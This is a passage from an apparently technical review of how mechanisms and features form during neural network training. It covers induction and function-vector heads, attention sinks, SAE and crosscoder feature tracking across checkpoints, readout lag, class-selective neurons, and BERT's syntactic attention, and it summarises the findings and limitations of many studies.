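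The discrepancy is larger for OLMo. It sees about as many tokens per update as Pythia, so by Aoyama and colleagues' formula its induction heads should start to form before 1 billion tokens. They left OLMo out of their analysis because they thought its earliest checkpoints probably came after the transition. Part of the gap with Xu's figure of 23 billion comes from Xu's stricter definition, which requires three heads to each pass a strict threshold and so is met later than the first sign of one head. Xu also used existing models, with only one seed of each, so the differences between the three models may not hold for other runs.

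An attention sink is a head that gives most of its attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Sinks become widespread much later than induction heads form, but in Pythia 1B and OLMoE the first sinks appear at the same checkpoint as the first induction heads. The table compares when a few induction heads have formed with when half of all heads have become sinks, so Xu's result concerns the spread of sinks, not their first appearance. In OLMo, sinks made up 7% of heads at 117 billion tokens and 70% at 264 billion. They never appeared in the first two layers of any of the three models.

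### Heads that represent a task

To complete the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give the opposite. It can't copy what followed an earlier "big", because the word hasn't appeared before. A function-vector (FV) head carries a representation of a task like giving the opposite.

To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then insert that average into a prompt whose answers they have shuffled, so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task. The head's FV score is

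probability of the right answer with the average inserted − probability without it

This is a form of activation patching, so it tests a head's effect on the answer, whereas the induction score measures only attention on repeated random tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, calculated induction and FV scores for every head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and took the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five. Still, the typical FV head had a higher induction score than about 90% of the model's heads, so the two properties are related.

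Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function vector (FV) heads greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples. Removing induction heads also reduced it, but most of that effect came from heads that scored high as both induction and FV heads. When they left the FV heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

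The result was different on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. On this measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing FV heads in all but the smaller models, but the difference shrank as models grew. So the jump that Olsson and colleagues observed is partly separate from the ability to learn a task from examples, even though researchers call both in-context learning.

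Yin and Steinhardt then examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, whereas FV scores kept rising until the end of training.

Accuracy on prompts with examples began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before there were strong FV heads. Something other than mature FV heads must have supported that early improvement, and induction heads are a natural candidate. Removing them from a checkpoint such as step 5,000 would test this. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations don't, because they were done on fully trained models, where much of the accuracy depends on FV heads.

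### Do function-vector heads develop from induction heads?

Many of the heads that became FV heads had high induction scores early in training, similar to those of induction heads. Their induction scores then declined as their FV scores increased. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from FV to induction. They suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, may help the network learn the more complex FV mechanism, which then largely replaces it.

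Timing partly explains why no heads changed in the opposite direction, from strong FV heads to induction heads. Strong FV heads did not yet exist around step 1,000, so a head could only have made this change after step 16,000, by which time most induction heads had already formed.

Some FV heads also had low induction scores at all eight training checkpoints. This suggests that an individual head doesn't need to go through an induction stage, although eight checkpoints could miss a brief one. The head might still need other heads in the network to have gone through one.

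Yin and Steinhardt also consider the possibility that these heads combine induction with something else rather than switching from one mechanism to another. As a head's attention pattern becomes more varied to support several functions, its induction score would fall even if it still performed induction. One difficulty for this idea is that removing only the FV heads without high induction scores still substantially reduces accuracy on prompts with examples.

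FV heads could depend on induction heads in two ways. They could use the induction heads' output while the model is running, or they could need induction heads only during training, because induction provides a good starting point for learning the later mechanism. The ablations suggest that FV heads in the larger models don't depend much on the induction heads' output, since those models can still learn tasks from examples without most of their induction heads. The ablations provide little evidence about whether FV heads need induction heads during training.

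Testing for dependence during training requires interfering with the early heads before the later ones form. Yin and Steinhardt leave this to future work, but there are several ways it could be done:

- **Blocking induction.** Researchers could suppress the output of induction heads for the first 20,000 steps and see whether FV heads still appear on time. They would need a control in which they suppress the same number of other heads, because any serious disruption might delay FV heads by slowing training in general.
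- **Moving induction forward.** Mixing each key with the previous one makes induction possible sooner. If FV heads also appeared sooner, that would support dependence, unless the mixed keys help FV heads directly.
- **Resetting particular heads.** Researchers could return the weights of future FV heads to random values once those heads have high induction scores. If FV heads then formed just as quickly from heads with no history of induction, the early stage would not be important.

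An experiment that changes the training data would be harder to interpret. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads did not form when only 30% of the training sequences contained a repeated pair of tokens. A researcher could train a model on such data and check whether FV heads still form. But text with little repetition probably also contains fewer lists and other passages that repeat a task, so FV heads could fail to form even if they don't depend on induction heads.

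### The heads that perform induction change during training

Even when a function persists, the heads that perform it can change. Xu compared the first set of induction heads to appear in each model with the set at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads in either set were in both. OLMo kept its early heads and added others later. OLMoE lost its two strongest early heads, whose attention to the correct token fell from more than 150 times the baseline to three times or less.

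Xu used ablation to test whether the heads that lost this attention pattern still mattered. In Pythia 1B, removing a group of them soon after they formed reduced accuracy on an artificial induction test by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, all of them had become attention sinks, and removing them made almost no difference (+0.3 points).

In OLMoE, removing the equivalent group lowered the score by 10.3 points early in training and by 4.0 at the end. One head in this group had become a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to its earlier occurrence. Removing it alone lowered the score by 3.1 points, even though it no longer had an induction head's attention pattern. Removing another head that had become a sink lowered the score by only 0.3. So whether an early head continues to matter seems to depend on what it turns into. The evidence is limited, because only OLMoE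 had heads that changed from induction to duplicate detection, and the full model got only about 4–5% of the test right at the end.

Xu describes duplicate detection as a step in induction, but it is not part of Olsson and colleagues' two-head circuit. In their circuit, the induction head itself compares the current token with what the previous-token head recorded. OLMoE may therefore have an additional way of performing induction. Xu supports this with a head that detected duplicates throughout training and never had an induction head's attention pattern. Removing it lowered the score by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

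Four of the nine heads in BERT's heuristic core also link repeated words. In OLMoE, such heads contribute to a rule that copies whatever followed the word's earlier occurrence. BERT reads in both directions and may use them differently.

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture of stability and change in how OLMo-7B recalls facts, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. They examined 40 checkpoints from 20 to 838 billion training tokens, and the final model. For each token in a sentence, they traced the model's output back through the heads and MLP layers that contributed most to it. They labelled a head "general" if it contributed across the whole sentence, and gave it a narrower label if it contributed mainly to the answers for one type of fact or for one particular fact.

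| Attention heads | At 20 billion tokens | Highest count reported |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to one type of fact | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to one answer | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

General heads made up 83% of the active heads at first and about 55% later. They had a 95% chance of keeping their role from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 48% for heads specific to one answer.

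This pattern does not show that specialised heads develop from general ones. Between 20 and 209 billion tokens, Hakimi and colleagues counted 115 switches from inactive to answer-specific and only seven from general to answer-specific. Heads specific to one type of fact were more likely to become general than general heads were to become specific to one type of fact. The new specialised heads could still use the output of the general ones, but the method traces contributions without testing what happens when a head is removed.

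The classification can also make general heads look more stable, because a head counts as general if it passes the threshold for whole sentences, even if it also has a narrower role. The study begins at 20 billion tokens, probably after induction heads have formed, so it cannot show which heads appeared first.

### Are early heads heuristics or parts of later circuits?

A previous-token head is hard to describe as a heuristic, because the information it provides, such as "the token before this one was 'Mrs'", is not itself a prediction. Different later components can use that information in a shallow rule or a sophisticated one. The experiment with mixed keys gives good evidence that induction heads need this information.

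An induction head predicts that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again. This rule works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred in training, so it generalises well on copying tasks. But it is a shallow heuristic for predicting language, where the same word is often followed by something different.

Olsson and colleagues show how one of their models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* changed while induction heads formed. The model became much better at predicting the last part of the repeated phrase "The Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The second case resembles the HANS pairs on which a shortcut fails.

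A model can benefit from this rule even when it is usually wrong. Aoyama and colleagues generated training text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages while controlling two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and reliability is how often the same continuation follows the repeat. When the frequency was 10%, induction heads formed at a reliability of 30% but not at 20%. At 30%, the rule gives the wrong continuation in seven cases out of ten. It still lowers the loss, because a 30% chance is far higher than the model would otherwise give to most tokens. Rarer repetition needs to be more reliable. Their fitted formula for the boundary,

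reliability = 0.156 × frequency⁻⁰·³⁷⁸

gives about 89% when the frequency is only 1%.

Induction heads can also contribute to less superficial computations. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that helps with translation by attending to the word in the other language whose translation should come next. Another head responded to patterns such as a month followed by an animal. Given "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same pattern, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. On similar examples, about 65% of its attention went to the right positions. Both heads also copied repeated random tokens, so they met the usual definition of an induction head.

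One possible explanation, from Olsson and colleagues, is that the head performs the same matching operation throughout, while earlier layers determine what it matches. The head copies if those layers supply only the word's identity, but can complete an analogy if they supply its meaning or category. They examined only a few such heads. If the explanation is right, a head that supports a shallow rule early in training could support a better one later with little change to the head. Head L4H0 in BERT, which is probably useful to both the overlap shortcut and the later rule, may be a similar case.

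One could test this for induction heads on passages where the repeated pattern breaks. A fully trained model may predict "Potter" correctly because later components override the induction heads' prediction of "Dursley", as the final layers of Du and colleagues' network overrode the correct sums. In that case, removing the induction heads should leave the model's prediction intact or improve it. If the model instead uses their output to detect that this "Mrs" is a different person, removing them should make the prediction worse.

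## Which features appear first in training?

Language models first match how often single tokens occur, then how often pairs of tokens occur, and only later learn patterns that depend on more of the text. The evidence about the features inside them is less clear. In one study, a small group of broadly active features has mostly formed after 1% of training. In another, detectors for grammatical categories replace earlier detectors for particular word endings. Both studies rely on tools that can make a feature seem to appear or vanish when the network has hardly changed.

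### Simple statistics come first

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that image classifiers rely on the mean and covariance of their inputs early in training and on more complex statistics later. The mean is the average value of each pixel, and the covariance describes how pairs of pixels vary together. Their evidence came partly from training networks on simplified versions of the data.

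In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed this set-up by training networks on real data and testing them on altered data. If a network uses only the mean and covariance, then giving images of one class the mean and covariance of another should change its answers, and removing all the more complex statistics should not reduce its accuracy.

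For the first test, they edited photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. For example, they gave the airplane images the mean and covariance of the bird images, changing each image as little as possible. A network that ignored the edit would answer "bird" much less than 10% of the time, because it would still recognise the airplane. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network chose the new class more than 40% of the time.

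The second test used generated images that matched a class's simple statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. To a person, the CIFAR-10 versions look nothing like airplanes or birds, yet networks classified many of them correctly early in training. Accuracy on images that matched only the statistics of individual pixels peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images that also matched the covariance. By the end of training, accuracy on the generated images was often below chance.

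Belrose and colleagues proved that the equivalent statistics for text are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs, triples and so on. They therefore generated text from these frequencies. Text based on pairs might read "in the end of a man is not be". Each word plausibly follows the last, but the sentence as a whole is not English. They measured the loss of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on this generated text throughout training.

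The loss on both single-token and pair text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, first on the single-token text. It then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models had begun to predict structure that the generated text lacks. After that it fell again, although in the smaller models it later gradually rose again. The second fall probably has a different cause from the first. Late in training, the 12-billion-parameter model predicted tokens near the end of a generated sequence better than those near the beginning, so it was apparently inferring the frequencies from the sequence itself. Induction heads support this kind of learning, but Belrose and colleagues describe their evidence for the link as correlational.

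Other work supports the same order. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) reports that transformers first learn interactions among a few tokens, then among progressively more. Biderman and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chang and Bergen, who found that a subnetwork for predicting from token pairs appears early in language model training.

But Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may learn simple patterns first because those patterns occur disproportionately often, rather than because they are simple. Either explanation would fit the overlap shortcut, which is simple and has about eight times as many supporting examples as contradicting ones in MNLI.

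### Following a feature from one checkpoint to the next

These tests measure predictions, so they don't show which features produce them. To find that out, researchers have to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints, which they do in two main ways.

One way to track features across checkpoints is to train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. The researcher runs two checkpoints on the same text and correlates their features' activations. If feature 12 in the earlier SAE and feature 4,071 in the later one are active on nearly the same tokens, they count as the same feature. A feature with no match in the earlier SAE counts as new, and one with no match in the later SAE counts as lost.

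The alternative is a crosscoder, a single dictionary fitted to all the checkpoints at once. If x₁ and x₂ are the activations of two checkpoints on the same token, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + b)

and reconstructs x₁ as D₁f + d₁ and x₂ as D₂f + d₂. The two checkpoints share the feature activations f, but each has its own matrix of directions, D₁ or D₂. A feature therefore has one activation on each token and a separate direction at each checkpoint. The longer its direction, the more it contributes to that checkpoint's activations. Researchers compare the lengths with

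relative decoder norm = length at checkpoint 2 / (length at checkpoint 1 + length at checkpoint 2)

The relative decoder norm measures how strong a feature is at one checkpoint compared with another, but not whether the feature has the same effect on the network at both. Suppose a feature's direction is (0.3, 0.4) at the first checkpoint and (0.9, 1.2) at the second. The lengths are 0.5 and 1.5, so the relative decoder norm is 1.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.75. A value of 0.5 would mean that the feature is equally strong at both checkpoints, and a value near 0 or 1 would mean that it belongs almost entirely to one of them. If the second direction were instead (1.2, −0.9), which is at right angles to the first, its length would still be 1.5 and the relative decoder norm would still be 0.75.

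The two methods can also represent the same change differently. For example, a feature might at first respond only to "women" and later to all plural nouns. A crosscoder has to use the same activations at both checkpoints, so it would probably show one feature fading while another grows. Separate SAEs could show a single feature broadening, if the old and new activations were similar enough to match.

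### About 50 features that persist

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) matched features across separate SAEs for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000) and four layers of each model. They accepted a match only if the correlation was at least 0.5, and called a feature persistent if its chain of matches was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

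They report 51 persistent features in the smaller model, out of 2,408 active at the end of training, and 49 out of 4,114 in the larger one. An appendix suggests that the 51 also had to be broad, meaning that the tokens they respond to include those of many narrower features. Persistence alone would apparently have given hundreds, since 43% of the quarter of features with the broadest activity at step 1,000 survived to the end in the smaller model.

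By step 1,000, 37 of the 51 (73%) and 29 of the 49 (59%) were already present. The smaller model could barely predict text at that point, with a loss above 5 nats compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. Features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards.

The definition exaggerates how early these features form, because a feature has to exist by step 40,000 to be present at four of the six checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues point out that the share present by step 1,000 rises from 73% to 86% if features must be present at five checkpoints, and to 100% if they must be present at all six. The 100% is true by definition, since step 1,000 is the first checkpoint. The share rises only because the total number of features shrinks, while the number present by step 1,000 stays at 37.

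To test whether the persistent features matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them from the four layers at once. They did the same with two comparison groups of about the same size. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats, beyond the error that the SAEs introduce, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
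| Broad but less persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

An increase of 0.90 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 40% of the probability it gave before. In the smaller model, the intervals for the two broad groups overlap heavily, so the evidence that persistence matters beyond breadth comes mainly from the larger model. But in the larger model, removing narrow features did more damage than removing broad, less persistent ones, so breadth alone doesn't make a feature important. Removing features one at a time showed no clear difference between broad and narrow ones.

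Of the smaller model's 51 persistent features, 32 had fairly clear meanings, such as word endings or words like "However" at the start of a sentence. Removing all 32 together raised the loss by 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19, which respond to things like fragments of Chinese characters, HTML separators and the symbol that replaces an unreadable character, unexpectedly raised it by 0.91 nats, with an interval from 0.06 to 2.55. The interval is wide, so much of the increase may come from a few passages with unusual characters or markup. Either way, the features that matter most in this test seem to help the model handle how text is split into tokens, and they have little to do with grammar or meaning.

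Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would persist, using six properties, including how widely a feature was active. The predictor had an AUC of 0.80 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger, which means it ranked a feature that would persist above one that wouldn't about four times in five. It is less useful for picking out persistent features when they are rare. In the smaller model, only 37 of 3,198 features at step 1,000 went on to qualify as persistent, and the predictor's top 37 choices included four of them, compared with an average of 0.4 for random choice. If persistent features did have to be broad, it's also unsurprising that early breadth helps to predict them.

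The tokens a feature responds to settled much earlier than its direction. Stecher and colleagues replaced the directions of the final model's persistent features with their directions from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, at least as much as removing the features did. So an early feature may already respond to the right tokens without yet having its final effect on the model's predictions.

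They also propose that these features "seed" later ones. By the end of training, 64% of the active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger one were linked to a persistent feature through chains of overlapping activity. But a feature that is active on many tokens will overlap with many others whether or not they depend on it. In the paper's main example, a feature in layer 8 has "descendants" in layer 2. Layer 2 runs before layer 8, so it can't use that feature's output.

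A feature can be broad and persistent without being a heuristic, and Stecher and colleagues did not test their models on examples where a shallow rule gives the wrong answer.

### From word endings to grammatical categories

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied features that help a model choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of three models with about 1 billion parameters each. For Pythia-1B, the main crosscoder covered checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. The model's accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion.

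For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated how much setting the feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

share for checkpoint c = size of the effect at c / sum of the sizes at all three checkpoints

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
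| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| "Woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Early in training, the features that mattered most tended to respond to particular words or parts of words, and many had no clear meaning. Features for whole grammatical categories became important later, some of them long after accuracy had levelled off. OLMo-1B showed a similar trend over a longer period.

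Of the feature studies discussed here, Bayazit and colleagues' comes closest to showing a model replacing a shallow rule with a more general one. A detector for "-ans" helps a model choose the verb after "vans" but not after "students", so a model with only such detectors would have to learn agreement word by word. A feature for plural nouns covers many words. But the study didn't test agreement on words for which the model lacked a detector, so we don't know whether the later features made it generalise better.

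They also didn't test whether the later features use the output of the earlier ones. The "-ans" detector could still provide input to the plural-noun feature from an earlier layer, and a crosscoder for the middle layer might miss this. A drop in a feature's share also doesn't mean that training has removed it. A detector for "man" had 52% of its effect at the first checkpoint, 1% at the second and 46% at the last.

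The third model, BLOOM-1B, learned from text in many languages. After 6 billion tokens of training, several of its important features worked in only one language, such as one that detected the main verb in English. Later, more features worked across languages, including one for words meaning "boss". By 341 billion tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many more of their ten most important features than before. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and much of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from punctuation.

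These results seem to conflict with those of Stecher and colleagues, who found that the lasting features were broad from the start, but the two studies selected different features. Stecher and colleagues counted a feature as active only if it responded to at least 0.5% of tokens, which probably excludes a detector for "-ans". Their study therefore can't show whether such detectors come before or after the broad features. Bayazit and colleagues examined only features that affect agreement, which they interpreted by hand.

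### Hidden states can be ahead of the output layer

Both the loss on generated text and the accuracy on verb agreement depend on a model's last step, which can lag behind the rest. A language model gives each token v in its vocabulary a score

score of v = h · wᵥ

where h is the final hidden state, the vector that the last layer produces, and wᵥ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, or readout. The readout has to learn too. The network could represent that a subject is plural before the rows for "is" and "are" can make use of it.

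He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found that at training step 512 of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly from the hidden state, while the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. Probes on an untrained network performed near chance, so the information emerged during training, although the network may not yet have been using it.

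To see how the readout develops, they fitted a crosscoder to its weights at 32 checkpoints. The crosscoder allows a feature to be active at some checkpoints and not others, a rule they took from one that Ge and colleagues built for activations in 2025. The Pythia readouts reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. The readout's rows also came to reflect word meaning early. In Pythia-160M, probes could identify all 35 word categories they tried, such as animal nouns, by step 1,000.

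They also trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The gap between what a probe could decode and what the model predicted closed by step 2,048 with a quarter of the usual rate, and by step 1,024 with the usual rate or four times that rate. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. This is good evidence that how fast the readout learns affects when an ability becomes visible. However, they trained only one model in each condition, and the readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

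This makes the dates above harder to interpret. Belrose and colleagues' loss curves show when a whole model can predict from token pairs, but its hidden layers may represent those pairs earlier. The same applies to other abilities that researchers date to the first 1–2% of pretraining. The difference should matter less for the BERT results, where the changes happened late in fine-tuning, although BERT's new output layer also had to be trained.

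### Vision transformers develop more specialised features

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed features in a small 12-layer image classifier as they trained it for 300 passes through ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes of images. They counted a feature as class-specific if it was active mainly on images of one class. In the layers whose features they classified, 70 of 825 active features (8%) were class-specific after the first pass and 461 of 1,406 (33%) at the end.

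The image features became more specific during training, while the language features that Bayazit and colleagues studied became more general, but in both studies the features that need little computation may come first. A token is part of a language model's input, so detecting a specific one like "-ans" takes very little computation, whereas detecting a specific object like a goldfish means combining information from many pixels. This explanation would also fit the order in which networks learn the statistics of their data, although neither study measured how much computation its features require.

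Järve and colleagues also found that features can move between layers. Most of this movement happened early in training and was towards earlier layers, averaging up to about 2.5 layers in some parts of the network. Features in the deeper layers settled first. A study that follows a single layer may therefore report that a feature has emerged or faded when it has only become easier to detect in another layer. Järve and colleagues trained one network on each of two datasets and did not repeat the analysis with other random seeds, so the details may not hold in general.

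### When a birth or a death comes from the tool

The main doubt about all these histories is that some features will have no match even when the network hasn't changed, because the two SAEs had different random starting points. Suppose that 30% of features fail to match at each comparison for this reason alone. Stecher and colleagues' study has five comparisons between step 1,000 and the end of training, so only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the features that the network kept throughout would have an unbroken chain.

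If SAEs also find broad features more reliably than narrow ones, broad features will seem to last longer. This may partly explain why 43% of the broadest quarter of features survived in the smaller model, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. To measure the effect, researchers could train two SAEs on the same checkpoint and count the features that don't match. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with independent initialisations, and the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, but similar totals don't show that the same features reappeared.

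They also found that the number of active SAE features in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the network kept improving. The SAE for that layer became so poor that replacing the activations with its reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. Ten times as much SAE training produced 38 active features instead of 37. The layer's activations had changed in a way that this kind of SAE could not represent, so the drop does not show that the network had lost nearly all the features it had there.

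Järve and colleagues tried to reduce false deaths by scoring each feature in two ways and keeping the higher score. They applied the feature's original SAE to the other checkpoint, and they looked for the feature's best match in an SAE trained on that checkpoint. This helps when a feature has changed direction or the second SAE has failed to find it, but the score can still be low if the feature has split into several. Taking the higher score also makes false matches more likely.

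Crosscoders remove the need for matching, but their results can depend on which checkpoints researchers include. In He, Shen and colleagues' main dictionary for the Pythia-1B readout, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When they fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, 0.02% did. They suggest that the early-decaying features may reflect the stage when the model predicts from token frequencies. That stage peaks at about the same time as these features, so a dictionary that starts at step 256 could miss it. However, the crosscoder may also need extra features to describe the nearly random weights at the start of training, and these would decay in the same way without having represented anything useful.

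## What happens to an early mechanism once a better one is learned?

Training can weaken an early mechanism, leave it in place after the network stops relying on it, or reuse its parts in a later one. In grokking, weight decay largely removes the memorising components. Other mechanisms only seem to disappear. For example, a rule based on the input's first symbol reappears on out-of-distribution inputs. Ablating a mechanism only in the finished network doesn't show whether the network relied on it earlier in training.

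### Neurons left over from the start of training

Image classifiers contain neurons that respond mostly to one class, such as goldfish, and researchers have often used these class-selective neurons to interpret networks. A neuron's selectivity is

(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is its average activation on the class it responds to most and r is its average activation on all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on goldfish and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

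Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that a neuron's selectivity poorly predicts how much it matters to the task. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. The penalty raised test accuracy by more than 2% in one network, and in another it cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every model. These results are causal evidence that networks can perform well with far fewer selective neurons, but they don't explain why such neurons form.

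Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied ResNet-50, which has four successive groups of layers, during training. The neurons' average class selectivity rose sharply in all four groups during the first pass through the data. Over the next few passes, it fell most of the way back in the first three groups but stayed high in the last, which has to separate the classes.

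They then removed neurons from one group at a time at different points in training, starting with the most selective neurons. In two of the first three groups, this did clearly more damage early in training than later, relative to the network's accuracy at the time. Removing neurons in random order did about the same damage throughout training. But even at the start, random removal did more damage than removing the most selective neurons first, so the selective neurons were important early on only compared with how important they were later.

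Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity in the first three groups. When the penalty applied from the start, accuracy was lower throughout training. When it began after one to five passes, accuracy was almost the same as without it. They conclude that the selective neurons in the finished network's early and middle layers are left over from an earlier stage when they were useful.

There is strong evidence that the network can later do without this selectivity, but weaker evidence that it needs selectivity at the start, because only large penalties on selectivity did much harm. The main experiment added 20 times the average selectivity to the loss. An average of 0.3 would add 6, nearly as much as the loss from guessing among 1,000 classes (6.9), and a penalty of that size could disrupt training in other ways. Networks also slowly recovered if the penalty ended after the first few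 passes through the training data.

The early burst may be a kind of shortcut. The first and last groups of layers represent images similarly at that stage, so Ranadive and colleagues speculate that later layers simply pass on crude class information from earlier ones. They did not test this directly.

### Attention to grammar that stays in place

BERT has attention heads that link words to their grammatical neighbours. In "builds ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to "ugly" and another may link it to "builds". Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this syntactic attention structure in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. To measure it, they found the head that best identified each grammatical relation and calculated how often its strongest attention link led to the right word. They tested grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect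 themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

In three BERT models pretrained from scratch with different random seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention appeared abruptly at the start of this fall and then levelled off, and BLiMP accuracy jumped shortly afterwards.

This order suggests that the grammatical ability depends on the attention pattern. But among 25 BERT models with different seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar or at predicting words. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened in training by changing the loss to

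prediction loss + λ · (attention between grammatically related words)

where the second term counts, for each related pair, the strongest attention from any head. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
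| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

With suppression throughout, neither jump clearly occurred. The model still beat the 50% expected from guessing on BLiMP, but its margin over chance was about 30% smaller than the normal model's. By 300,000 steps the gap had grown, with the suppressed model scoring 62% and the normal model 75%, although both figures have a standard error of five points.

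This is causal evidence that much of BERT's grammatical ability depends on something the penalty removes, though that may not be attention to grammar itself. Grammatically related words are often close together, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be a structure closely related to the one they measured. Penalising attention to words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated would help to distinguish the effect of grammar from that of distance.

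When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, the loss curve bent sharply at about step 6,000, much earlier than in normal training, and for a while the suppressed model predicted words better than the normal one. They infer that it was learning a competing strategy that syntactic attention usually holds back. This strategy seems to rely on more distant words, because the suppressed model attended less to the nearest words and improved at using long stretches of context before it improved at using short ones.

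Chen and colleagues' other evidence for competition is that brief suppression improves the model, but the benefit is small. At 100,000 steps the loss was 0.02 lower, and the BLiMP and GLUE scores were not significantly better. By 300,000 steps, quality did not differ significantly. They also chose to suppress for 3,000 steps because that gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, and choosing the length this way tends to exaggerate the benefit.

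Competition alone doesn't explain the timing well either. The best time to lift the penalty was step 3,000, before the bend that marks the alternative strategy. Lifting it during the bend produced the worst models, and after longer suppression syntactic attention never rose abruptly. With the penalty lifted at step 3,000, syntactic attention formed sooner and more strongly. Chen and colleagues suggest that what the model learns in those first steps also provides better features for it. If so, the early learning helps syntactic attention as well as competing with it.

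They also describe how ablation can mislead. An early mechanism may become useless but remain so entangled with the rest of the network that other components have to cancel its output. Removing the mechanism would then hurt performance, because those components would still produce the cancelling signal. This could in principle apply to L4H0, the BERT head whose removal roughly halves accuracy on examples with swapped subjects and objects. It seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the leftover signal should also affect accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs, which barely changes.

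### In-context learning that fades

Syntactic attention levels off and remains. By contrast, in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning emerged and then disappeared. They trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, with a ninth image at the end whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth.

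Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either recall the label from its weights or find a matching image in the sequence and copy its label, which is in-context learning. To tell the two apart, Singh and colleagues tested the network on sequences that assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random, where only copying can do better than 50%.

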